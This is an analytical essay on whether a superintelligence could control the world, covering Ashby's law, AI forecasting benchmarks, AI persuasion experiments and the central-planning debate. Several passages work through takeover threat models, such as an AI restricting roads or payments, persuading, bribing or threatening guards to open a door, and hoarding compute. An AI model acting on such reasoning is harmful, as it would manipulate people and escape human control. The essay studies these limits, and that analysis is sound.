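A controller who sees a problem can correct it only if she has a suitable response. Ross Ashby expressed this as the *law of requisite variety*. For example, suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and should always point to 0. A disturbance leaves it at any of the eight positions with equal probability. The controller sees where it is but has only two responses, leaving it alone or turning it back by one.

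She can turn 1 back to 0, 3 to 2, 5 to 4 and 7 to 6, which still leaves four possible outcomes. No other pair of turns would do better. The same turn always moves two different positions to two different places, so with two responses, at most two disturbances can end in the same outcome, and eight disturbances must produce at least four outcomes. In bits,

uncertainty of outcome ≥ uncertainty of disturbance − variety of responses = 3 − 1 = 2

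More intelligence wouldn't help her, because she already knows exactly where the dial is. She needs more responses, more time or a looser goal. If she could act seven times before the next disturbance, she could always bring the dial back to 0 one position at a time. If 0, 2, 4 and 6 were all acceptable, two responses would be enough. Ashby's law therefore makes total control, which accepts only one outcome, much harder than outcome control.

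Many goals still require a great variety of responses. To keep a country prosperous, an AI would have to deal with crop diseases, bank failures, strikes and power cuts, and no single response would work for all of them. A superintelligence might be very good at choosing responses, but it would also need vehicles, factories and willing people to carry them out.

Feedback also depends on staying in contact with the system. If the pinball controller knows the ball's position to within 1 mm and then loses sight of it for two bounces, her uncertainty grows to 2.5 cm, more than the radius of a disk. Distance also delays feedback. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, while a spacecraft takes about seven minutes to descend through the Martian atmosphere and land, so its onboard computer has to steer it instead of engineers on Earth. A superintelligence could likewise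 place local controllers wherever it needed quick corrections, but someone would have to build them, and an opponent could destroy them or cut their connections.

Some things, such as atomic noise inside a living brain, may be too small for anyone to observe and correct. In that case, feedback would help only if the controller could accept a less detailed goal, such as getting a person to sign a contract.

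### Why adaptation needs prediction

In *Facing Complexity*, the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson (2011) distinguishes prediction, in which a system acts before a disturbance affects it, from adaptation, in which the system changes its behaviour in response. He argues that prediction is desirable because some disturbances could destroy the system. But nobody can predict every disturbance, so the system must also be able to adapt. Adaptation is especially important when a solution changes the problem it was supposed to solve, since a plan that was once the best possible may soon be out of date.

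Gershenson's main example is road traffic. He estimates that forecasts of a vehicle's position are useful for little more than two minutes, because of pedestrians, distracted drivers, roadworks and other vehicles. City engineers often time traffic lights by when they expect an average flow of cars to arrive. He proposes that each light should instead favour the street where more vehicles are waiting or approaching. Cars on quieter streets wait a little longer, and others join them until they form a group. A large enough group turns the next light green before it arrives, and the gaps between groups let traffic cross from other directions.

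Gershenson reports that this method cuts waiting times by more than half. The lights don't communicate directly with each other, and no one has to predict where any particular car is going. Whoever installs the lights gets the shorter waits they wanted but no control over individual journeys. The lights still rely on a very short forecast, that cars approaching a junction will soon reach it.

Purely reactive control works when the damage done before each correction is small. A traffic light that responds ten seconds late delays drivers by ten seconds, but a city that waits until after its first earthquake to design buildings for earthquakes has responded too late. An AI that relied on feedback would still need forecasts of dangers it could not survive or reverse. It would not need to know when many of these dangers would occur, just as engineers can design a building to withstand earthquakes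 without knowing when the next one will strike.

### Making the world easier to predict

A controller can also change the system until it needs little prediction or correction. In the equation for *x*(*t* + 1), this means reducing |*a*| below 1, so that errors shrink on their own. A car drifts off course unless the driver keeps steering, while rails keep a train on course without steering. Kapitza's vibration similarly stabilizes an upright pendulum.

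Gwern applies this idea to pinball. Someone who cared only about the score wouldn't have to play as the designers intended. She could block some of the ball's paths with objects pushed in through the coin slot, guide a magnetic ball from outside, or open the back of the machine and reprogram it. None of this would require her to predict how the ball will bounce. Chaos limits what she can do within the rules, but an agent in the real world may be able to change or ignore the rules.

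The same approach could greatly reduce the damage from hurricanes without making them any easier to predict. Instead of trying to predict each storm months ahead, weaken it as it forms, or steer it away from land, Gwern suggests that a government could change taxes and insurance decades in advance so that fewer people live on exposed coasts.

Limiting people's choices can also make them more predictable. If ten roads lead out of a city, someone who wants to stop a particular driver has to guess which road she will take or watch all ten. If he closes nine, he needs only one checkpoint. An AI with control over roads, payments or communications could similarly narrow people's choices without understanding people any better.

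Simplification has drawbacks, including the damage that suppressing variation can do to a complex system. It also requires power. The man with the checkpoint doesn't need to predict the driver's route, but he needs the authority or force to close nine roads and keep them closed while other people try to reopen them.

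## How well AI systems forecast events and influence people

Even a controller who can correct mistakes needs to know roughly what each action will do, and often needs other people to cooperate. Researchers have measured how well AI systems forecast events and persuade people. By late 2026, the best systems forecast about as well as the best people, and in written conversations they persuaded strangers better than the experts who competed against them.

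### The Brier score

A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

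A mediocre score can result from a lack of skill or from events that no one could predict better. If certain events happen 80% of the time, and nothing anyone could learn would separate the cases in advance, the best possible forecast is 0.8 every time, which scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average. A careless forecaster might also average 0.16 on questions where a better one would score almost zero. Identifying a limit on predictability takes other evidence, such as many different methods levelling off at the same score.

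### Early evidence for low ceilings

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes for families when their child was 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. The teams received data from a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the child's birth and had recorded almost 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. They also received the age-15 outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the rest.

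Salganik and colleagues measured accuracy by *R*², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complicated machine-learning methods did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

So many teams failing in the same way is good evidence that the methods of the time could not have learned much more from the records. It isn't evidence of a limit on what anyone could know, because about 2,000 families are too few to learn how thousands of variables interact, and the records stopped six years before the outcomes. For example, a parent might lose her job because her employer went bankrupt when the child was 14. The family's earlier answers would not have revealed that, but the employer's accounts might have.

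In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Travis Martin and colleagues tried to separate prediction errors caused by missing data from those caused by real unpredictability. They studied cascades on Twitter, in which people repost a link and their followers repost it again. Their best model, which used data from hundreds of millions of tweets, explained less than half the variation in how far links spread. They then simulated cascades on an artificial network, where they could release the same item repeatedly and measure how much its success varied by luck alone. In the simulations, very accurate prediction required almost perfect knowledge of how appealing each item was, and small errors in that knowledge sharply reduced the best possible accuracy.

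The simulation shows that luck can limit prediction even for someone who knows the whole network, but how much it does so depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter. Martin and colleagues considered only forecasts made before a link began to spread. Someone who watches the first hour of reposts has much better information, and someone who wants a message to spread can post a hundred versions and promote the one that catches on.

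### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people already forecast many social events nearly as well as possible, because chance plays such a large part in them. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

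When they wrote this, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead. The gap has since almost closed.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with the public and with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI points out that the systems can't have seen the answers in training, because the events haven't happened yet. Half the questions in each round are *dataset questions*, which a program writes from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

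In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had caught up on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list for these questions. AI is well suited to dataset questions because answering them involves looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. Market questions more often require judgment about one-off events, and Cassi's system became the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on those too.

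Thirty-nine superforecasters made the human forecasts in this comparison on one day in July 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, and did little of either in this test. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

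AI systems may also be copying the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. The comparison puts forecasters at a slight disadvantage, because it uses prices ten days newer than the ones they saw. But three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by submitting the price they were shown.

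Dominus also compared the institute's own simple AI forecasters with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it. Copying the price would have scored 71. Much of the apparent skill of ordinary models on these questions therefore came from the people and programs trading in the markets.

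Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market, and both had seen the market price. On the superforecasters' 57 market questions with known answers, their average Brier score was 0.083, against 0.100 for the market (lower is better). Cassi's system had a slightly larger advantage over the market, but on different questions. These results support the claim that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters perform about equally well, but they are little evidence of how well either would do without a market price to start from.

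### Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting website Metaculus compares bots with humans more directly by having a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same new questions as the bots. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of the best bots against the Pros for each season. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

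| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These points compare the logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave it a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% lower.

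The summer result is consistent with a tie or a modest lead for either side. Individual Pros still had an advantage. Four of the ten beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Progress has been faster than some expected. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research up to May 2026, extrapolated from the existing trend and estimated that simple bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027. The teams of bots that nearly tied with the Pros in 2026 were more elaborate, so their result doesn't disprove that estimate. The review also gave a reason to doubt several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters. Those tests used events that had already happened, so a model may have remembered the outcome or found it in a search result with the wrong date.

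In September 2026, an AI won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. However, the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

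*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models, each forecasting only once, had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market (lower is better), even after allowing for the market's ability to keep updating. An earlier study had found such a group as good as a human crowd, but that crowd consisted of volunteers who also forecast only once, whereas people in a market can respond to one another's information.

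Some AI developers report large profits from betting against these markets. One turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the site Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the site's history, so it is a poor guide to what AI bettors usually earn.

### Harder kinds of question

All these tests favour short-term forecasts, because researchers need to know the answers soon. Forecasts in the Cup extend about four months ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

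Skilled forecasters can see considerably further ahead than ordinary ones. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The typical forecaster was therefore well short of the limit of what can be predicted. Nobody knows whether AI could forecast as reliably several years ahead, because capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked one system whether colds and other respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, and after five minutes the system gave a 7% chance. No one will be able to check that forecast for years, and a single outcome could not show whether 7% was a good estimate.

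To steer events, an AI must also be able to predict what would happen if it acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on *conditional forecasts*, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. The AI systems of about a year earlier did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute believed that AI still trailed the best superforecasters on them in late 2026.

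Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a controller. For example, a recession may lead voters to replace the government and then continue under the next one. Recessions would then be more likely after the opposition wins, even though the opposition didn't cause them. To separate cause from correlation, the institute is testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. Nobody can replay the real world this way, so an AI would have to learn causes from experiments or from cases that differ in many ways at once.

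According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Forecasting from how often something happened in the past works for most subjects, but may work badly when the past is a poor guide. A superintelligence that transformed the world could face the same problem in forecasting many other subjects.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still held at the end of 2026. AI had caught up with trained people but had not clearly passed them on tests that mix geopolitics with sport, finance and the weather. Their explanation, that people were already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, is less certain. If it is right, AI scores should level off just above human ones, but the results so far would look much the same if AI were going to keep improving well past the human level.

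### Experiments on persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Half the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

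The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. One group was selected through a tournament of 1,154 people. Another was made up of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

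| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

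The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

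In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6p over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3p.

These results contradict any general claim that AI can't outdo trained persuaders, but Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing an opinion about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's own interests. The results don't test whether AI is unusually good at getting people to hand over their savings or betray their employer.

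The setting also favoured AI. Participants were paid to read long messages from a stranger, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text. A friend or a trusted doctor might do better than any of the study's human persuaders. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would make the change last.

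### Chaos in the brain and control of one person

AI Impacts has argued that chaos in the brain makes people harder to manipulate than many believe, because a superintelligence could not reliably find the best message by testing thousands on a simulated copy of the listener. Chaos would also make it harder to design an image or sentence that forces one exact reaction from a person, as researchers can do with some image-recognition programs. AI Impacts suggested checking the argument against the most effective brainwashing by humans, but had not done so.

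The experiments show that persuasion doesn't depend on such a simulation. The AI had instructions to give people relevant information, and it quickly gave them a lot of it. The average effect was fairly predictable, even though individual responses were not. Chaos may therefore rule out manipulation that relies on simulation but still allow easier methods.

AI Impacts could still be right that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, so the AI still failed to persuade about half of them. But these were single conversations with AI systems from 2025 and 2026, and we can't infer from them how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

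An average effect also does not amount to control of an individual. An average rise of 14 points could mean that everyone moved by 14 points, or that one person in five moved by 70 and the others did not move. In the second case, a persuader who needs to persuade one particular person will probably fail.

How much an AI can control through persuasion depends on how many people its plan requires it to persuade. Suppose, generously, that it has a 48% chance of winning over any opponent, and that each person decides independently. If it talks to 10,000 opponents, it will almost certainly win over between 4,650 and 4,950 of them, which could decide a close election. If it needs all five members of a committee to agree, its chance of success is 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%. If it needs only one of five guards to open a door, its chance is 1 − 0.52⁵, or about 96%.

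Real guards would be harder to persuade than survey participants, because they could lose their jobs for opening the door and one guard might warn the others. But an AI could offer guards money or threaten them, which none of the experiments allowed.

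## Central planning and knowledge held by many people

Economists have argued for a century about whether one authority could run a whole economy. No other debate has examined in as much depth whether a single mind could direct a complex society, and several recent contributors ask whether AI changes the answer.

The debate over central planning began in Vienna after the First World War. As Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* recounts, the economist Otto Neurath argued that the war had shown that governments could plan a complex economy, perhaps even without money. His colleague Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that a state which owned every mine and factory could not tell which uses of them were wasteful. Suppose a planner can make water pipes from copper or from plastic. Copper pipes use more metal, while plastic ones use more oil and labour. To compare them, the planner has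 to express copper, oil and labour in a common unit. Market prices do this because separate owners bid against one another. If the state owns all the copper, nobody bids for it, so it has no genuine price.

Some of Mises's followers conclude that AI makes no difference. Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) presents the economist Saifedean Ammous's view that planning fails for lack of property rights, not for lack of knowledge. This goes too far, because a planner who knew what everyone wanted and every way of producing it could calculate what society gives up by using another kilogram of copper and use that figure as a price. Owners also have a reason to avoid waste, since they lose their own money, but an AI might avoid it for other reasons, depending on its goals. Mises's argument therefore depends heavily on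 what a planner can know.

### A shortage of tin

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) made knowledge the centre of the debate about central planning. Hayek imagines that tin becomes scarcer because someone has found a new use for it or a source has closed. In an example with invented numbers, at a price of *p* pounds per kilogram, users want 100 − 2*p* tonnes a month and mines supply 3*p* tonnes. Demand equals supply at £20, when users buy 60 tonnes a month.

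Then a mine floods, and supply falls to 2*p*. At £20, users still want 60 tonnes but the mines deliver only 40. Buyers bid the price up to £25, where demand and supply are both 50 tonnes. A can maker now switches to aluminium because switching costs it £23 for each kilogram of tin saved. An electronics firm that would have to spend £40 to save a kilogram keeps buying tin. The can maker's orders make aluminium scarcer, so other aluminium users economise too. None of these firms has to know about the flood, and nobody has to investigate which of them can most easily do without tin.

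The price shows each firm how much other users would pay for another kilogram of tin, but not why tin is scarce. Hayek thinks it significant that firms don't need to know the reason, which is true for decisions they can reverse next week. But if switching to aluminium requires a machine that pays for itself only after three years of expensive tin, the can maker needs to know whether the mine will reopen in a month. Prices for future delivery can help where they exist. The price also leaves out harm to people who neither buy nor sell tin, such as those who live downstream of the mine, and it reflects the wishes of richer people more than those of poorer people.

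Hayek doesn't say that central planning is logically impossible. He allows that a single mind with all the information might have reached the same solution, though even that mind would have to attach a number like a price to each resource. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, likewise finds that neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. Hayek's work contains three separate claims about why no planner has the information:

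- *Scattered knowledge.* Each person knows facts that others don't. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who earns a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half empty.
- *Tacit knowledge.* People can do things that they can't fully explain, such as judging from a customer's manner whether to offer a discount.
- *Undiscovered knowledge.* Nobody knows some facts until people compete and try things.

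### Lange's computer

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in the 1930s by proposing that a planning board find prices through trial and error. It would raise a price when demand exceeded supply and lower it when supply exceeded demand. If the board raised the price of tin by £1 for every 10 tonnes of shortage, the price would go from £20 to £22, £23.20 and £23.92, gradually approaching £25.

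In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in under a second. He considered the market a slow, pre-electronic computing device that can swing back and forth without settling. But he conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that the market would have to confirm a computer's forecasts.

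Lange was largely right about computation. Hayek and Lionel Robbins had objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. Solving a million linear equations by the standard method takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which the fastest supercomputers can do in roughly a second. A real economy is not linear, but approximate answers would often be good enough.

Finding the right equations is harder than solving them. The equation 100 − 2*p* = 2*p* is easy to solve, but its numbers summarise what thousands of firms would do at prices that nobody has yet charged. *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (Conversable Economist, 2023) reports that the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela reply that Lange mistook a problem of knowledge for one of computation. Hayek adds that statistics discard details people need. Two identical loads of steel in different cities look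 the same in a national total, but a builder who needs steel by Friday may be able to use only one of them.

Modern data collection weakens this last point, because tills, phones and sensors can record each load separately. People may still mislead a planner. For example, a factory manager who expects a production quota has a reason to understate what the factory can make. A superintelligence could catch many such lies by checking reports against delivery and electricity records, but it would need access to those records.

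Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) gives a different defence of markets. Economists have proved that, under idealised conditions, no other system can allocate goods efficiently with less communication than competitive markets need. Better computers can't change this. But the theorem shows only that markets keep communication to a minimum, and a planner with fast networks might handle much more.

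More computing power therefore helps most with the obstacle of scattered knowledge, provided the planner can also collect the data. Nobody has tested this on a whole economy. In the early 1970s, Chile tried to manage its economy from a computerised control room in Santiago, but Pinochet's coup ended the experiment, as APG's *AI and the upside-down world* notes. The experiment's end is thus weak evidence of whether the method could have worked.

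### Planning inside large firms

Large companies already plan on a big scale. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes a system that Mrs. Fields Cookies introduced in the 1980s, which gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store stocked.

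These firms have an easier task than a national planner. Walmart can look up the price of almost anything it uses, and if it plans badly, its customers can go elsewhere. Its success is good evidence that one organisation can handle a great deal of scattered information, but weak evidence that it could do so without a surrounding market. But a reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute blog points out that an economy could still become far more centralised even if it can't be completely planned.

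Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a mathematical model to work out when centralisation pays. Suppose a chain has *N* similar shops, and headquarters can process information about *K* of them. Coordination by headquarters makes a manager's extra effort λ times as valuable. Without headquarters, she could achieve only a fraction α of its uncoordinated value. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

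With 100 shops and α = ½, the right-hand side is about 15 if headquarters can process only ten shops and 1.5 if it can process all of them. If coordination doubles the value of effort, headquarters must be able to process at least 76 shops to meet the condition.

This assumes that headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If it can't, local ownership does better in the model. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she can still profit from that knowledge if she leaves the chain.

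AI could change both parts of the calculation. It increases *K*, and it can turn some tacit knowledge into something headquarters can store and copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that extract skilled employees' working habits from transcripts and recordings of their eye movements. They accept that people still have advantages in physical skills, in reading faces and voices, and in rare situations with little data, but they expect these advantages to shrink.

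Others doubt that this will be enough. DBx (2026), a blogger at Cafe Hayek, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which argues that useful knowledge is tacit, local and short-lived, and is as hard to gather for a central AI as for a human planner. But a planner doesn't need a worker to explain a skill if it can learn by watching her. With more computing power, a planner can therefore acquire some tacit knowledge, but only where someone can record people at work or machines can practise for themselves.

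Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. For example, it could give a restaurant owner the tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains that headquarters has, so that the owner no longer needed to belong to a chain. If many people have access to capable AI, small firms might gain more than large ones. He also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about command economies.

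The evidence so far is mixed. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today, which fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction. But Goldfarb points to Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, which give millions of small sellers tools for payments, deliveries and data analysis. Even a market with four dominant retailers is very different from one with a single planner.

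### Whether the economy can outrun the planner

One reply is that a planner can never catch up, because people will also use AI to invent more products, write more complicated contracts and change their plans more often. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this "red queen" scenario, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

In their formula, if the number of shops doubles and headquarters can process twice as many, the condition for centralisation stays almost the same. The planner may even fall behind if it has to consider how decisions affect one another, because doubling the number of businesses from one thousand to two thousand roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from about 500,000 to about two million.

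However, the reply depends on the public's AI improving about as fast as the planner's. A planner with a large lead could keep it by denying others the best systems or the computers to run them. It could also limit the economy's complexity by banning certain products or contracts. AI agents might make the economy easier to observe because their transactions leave digital records, although the agents could encrypt or falsify them.

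Much of the added complexity may not affect the planner's goal either. A thousand new kinds of biscuit would make it much harder to predict what each person will eat, but hardly any harder to ensure that everyone has enough food. Under Ashby's law, a planner needs enough different responses to counter only the disturbances that threaten its goal. The rejoinder is therefore strong against total control of an economy where many people have comparable AI, but much weaker against outcome control by a planner that is far ahead. Nobody has measured which side is improving faster.

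### Finding out by competing

The claim about undiscovered knowledge comes mainly from Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English translation of his 1968 lecture. He points out that holding a race would be absurd if everyone knew who would win, and that competition between firms is likewise useful only because its results are unpredictable. Hayek argues that people have to discover through competition which things are worth producing, whereas economists usually start from a given list of scarce goods.

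Suppose a baker invents a new kind of bread. Her customers can't say whether they would buy it every day because they have never tasted it. She finds out by selling it, and other bakers copy her or avoid her mistake. Lange similarly observed that people began to want television sets only after someone had created a television industry, but he didn't draw Hayek's conclusion. Mises Wire applies the point to AI, arguing that the data a planner's computers would need don't exist until people act.

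More computing power can't retrieve data that don't exist, but it might make some experiments unnecessary. A superintelligence that understood taste and nutrition much better than any baker might correctly predict that a bread would fail. It could also experiment, for example by opening ten bakeries with ten different recipes. Discovery requires trials, but it isn't obvious that rivals must run them.

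A planner that experiments still has to give up some control. It tests ten recipes because it doesn't know which will succeed, so it can't fix the result in advance. It also has to allow some trials it expects to fail, because its expectations may be wrong. Undiscovered knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle to total control and to any plan fixed in advance. It is a smaller obstacle to outcome control, since a planner can pursue cheap and nourishing food without first deciding what the food will be.

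Hayek admits that his theory is hard to test, because nobody can measure how much competition has discovered without knowing what there was to discover. He relies instead on history, which he thinks clearly shows that societies with competition discover more. This history is evidence against human planners, who had neither a superintelligence's knowledge nor its ability to run many trials at once. He also concedes that the economy could produce more than a market does if one computer held all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire.

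### If the planner knew everything

Hayek bases his defence of freedom on the same ignorance. FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960), an extract from his book *The Constitution of Liberty*, argues that we should let people act freely because we don't know who will discover something useful. A freedom that only one person in a million uses may benefit society more than one that everybody uses, so it makes no sense to allow only the freedoms whose benefits we can foresee.

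Hayek acknowledges that if people were omniscient, "there would be little case for liberty." A superintelligence would not be omniscient, but it could still weaken his argument. He thought that the difference between what the wisest and the most ignorant people know is small compared with all the knowledge a civilisation uses. That might no longer be true if one system knew much of what everyone else knew.

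Hayek also observes that freedom makes complete foresight impossible. A planner could therefore make its forecasts more accurate by restricting what people may do. The better forecasts would not show that the lost freedom was useless, because nobody would see what people might have discovered with it.

The economist David Henderson replied on Econlib (2017) that Hayek "badly overstates" his point, and that a strong case for freedom would remain even if everyone knew exactly how people would use it. A planner might also know what people want and not intend to give it to them. Acemoglu (2023), writing about the hope that AI could make socialism work, warns that concentrated power would be dangerous even if an AI could do all the market's calculations. He gives the example of the Soviet famine that killed five million Ukrainians. More knowledge might keep a planner from causing such a famine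 by mistake, but it could also help a planner cause one on purpose.

Hayek's last warning applies even to a planner that is far from omniscient. If a society forbade every attempt that looked wasteful according to the best available knowledge, people could eventually predict the results of everything they were still allowed to do, and would no longer fail or be disappointed. Hayek thinks such a civilisation might come to a standstill while there was still much to discover, because nothing would happen that could teach anyone anything new.

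## The argument that complete predictability leaves no novelty

Hayek's standstill would come from a ban on whatever looked wasteful. A more sweeping argument holds that no ban is necessary, because complete predictability would end novelty by itself:

1. A thing is new only if it surprises an observer.
2. Nothing surprises an observer who can predict everything.
3. Therefore, if anyone could predict everything, nothing would be new.
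4. Evolution, markets and science depend on new things.
5. Therefore, if anyone could predict everything, evolution, markets and science would stop.

Whether this works depends on what "new" means and on who the observer is.

### A definition of open-endedness

Researchers who simulate evolution on computers have long wanted a system that never runs out of new things. They call this property *open-endedness*. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it in terms of an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another, such as the papers of a research laboratory. After seeing the first *t* papers, the observer uses what she has learned to predict a later paper, number *T*. Her loss, ℓ(*t*, *T*), measures how badly she does, for example by her surprise in bits. E stands for the average over chance. The system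 is open-ended for her if it meets two conditions:

*Novelty:* for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

*Learnability:* whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Novelty means that if she stopped learning today, there would always be a later paper that was harder for her to predict. Learnability means that the more papers she has read, the better she predicts any given later one. Suppose that after she has read *t* papers, her average surprise at paper number *T* is *T* − *t* bits. After reading four papers, her average surprise would be 6 bits for the tenth and 16 for the twentieth, so the papers are novel. After reading eight, it would be only 2 bits for the tenth, so they are also learnable.

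Static on a television screen fails the test. A viewer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that the static gets no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the viewer may be surprised each time, but she can't learn to predict the next channel from the earlier ones.

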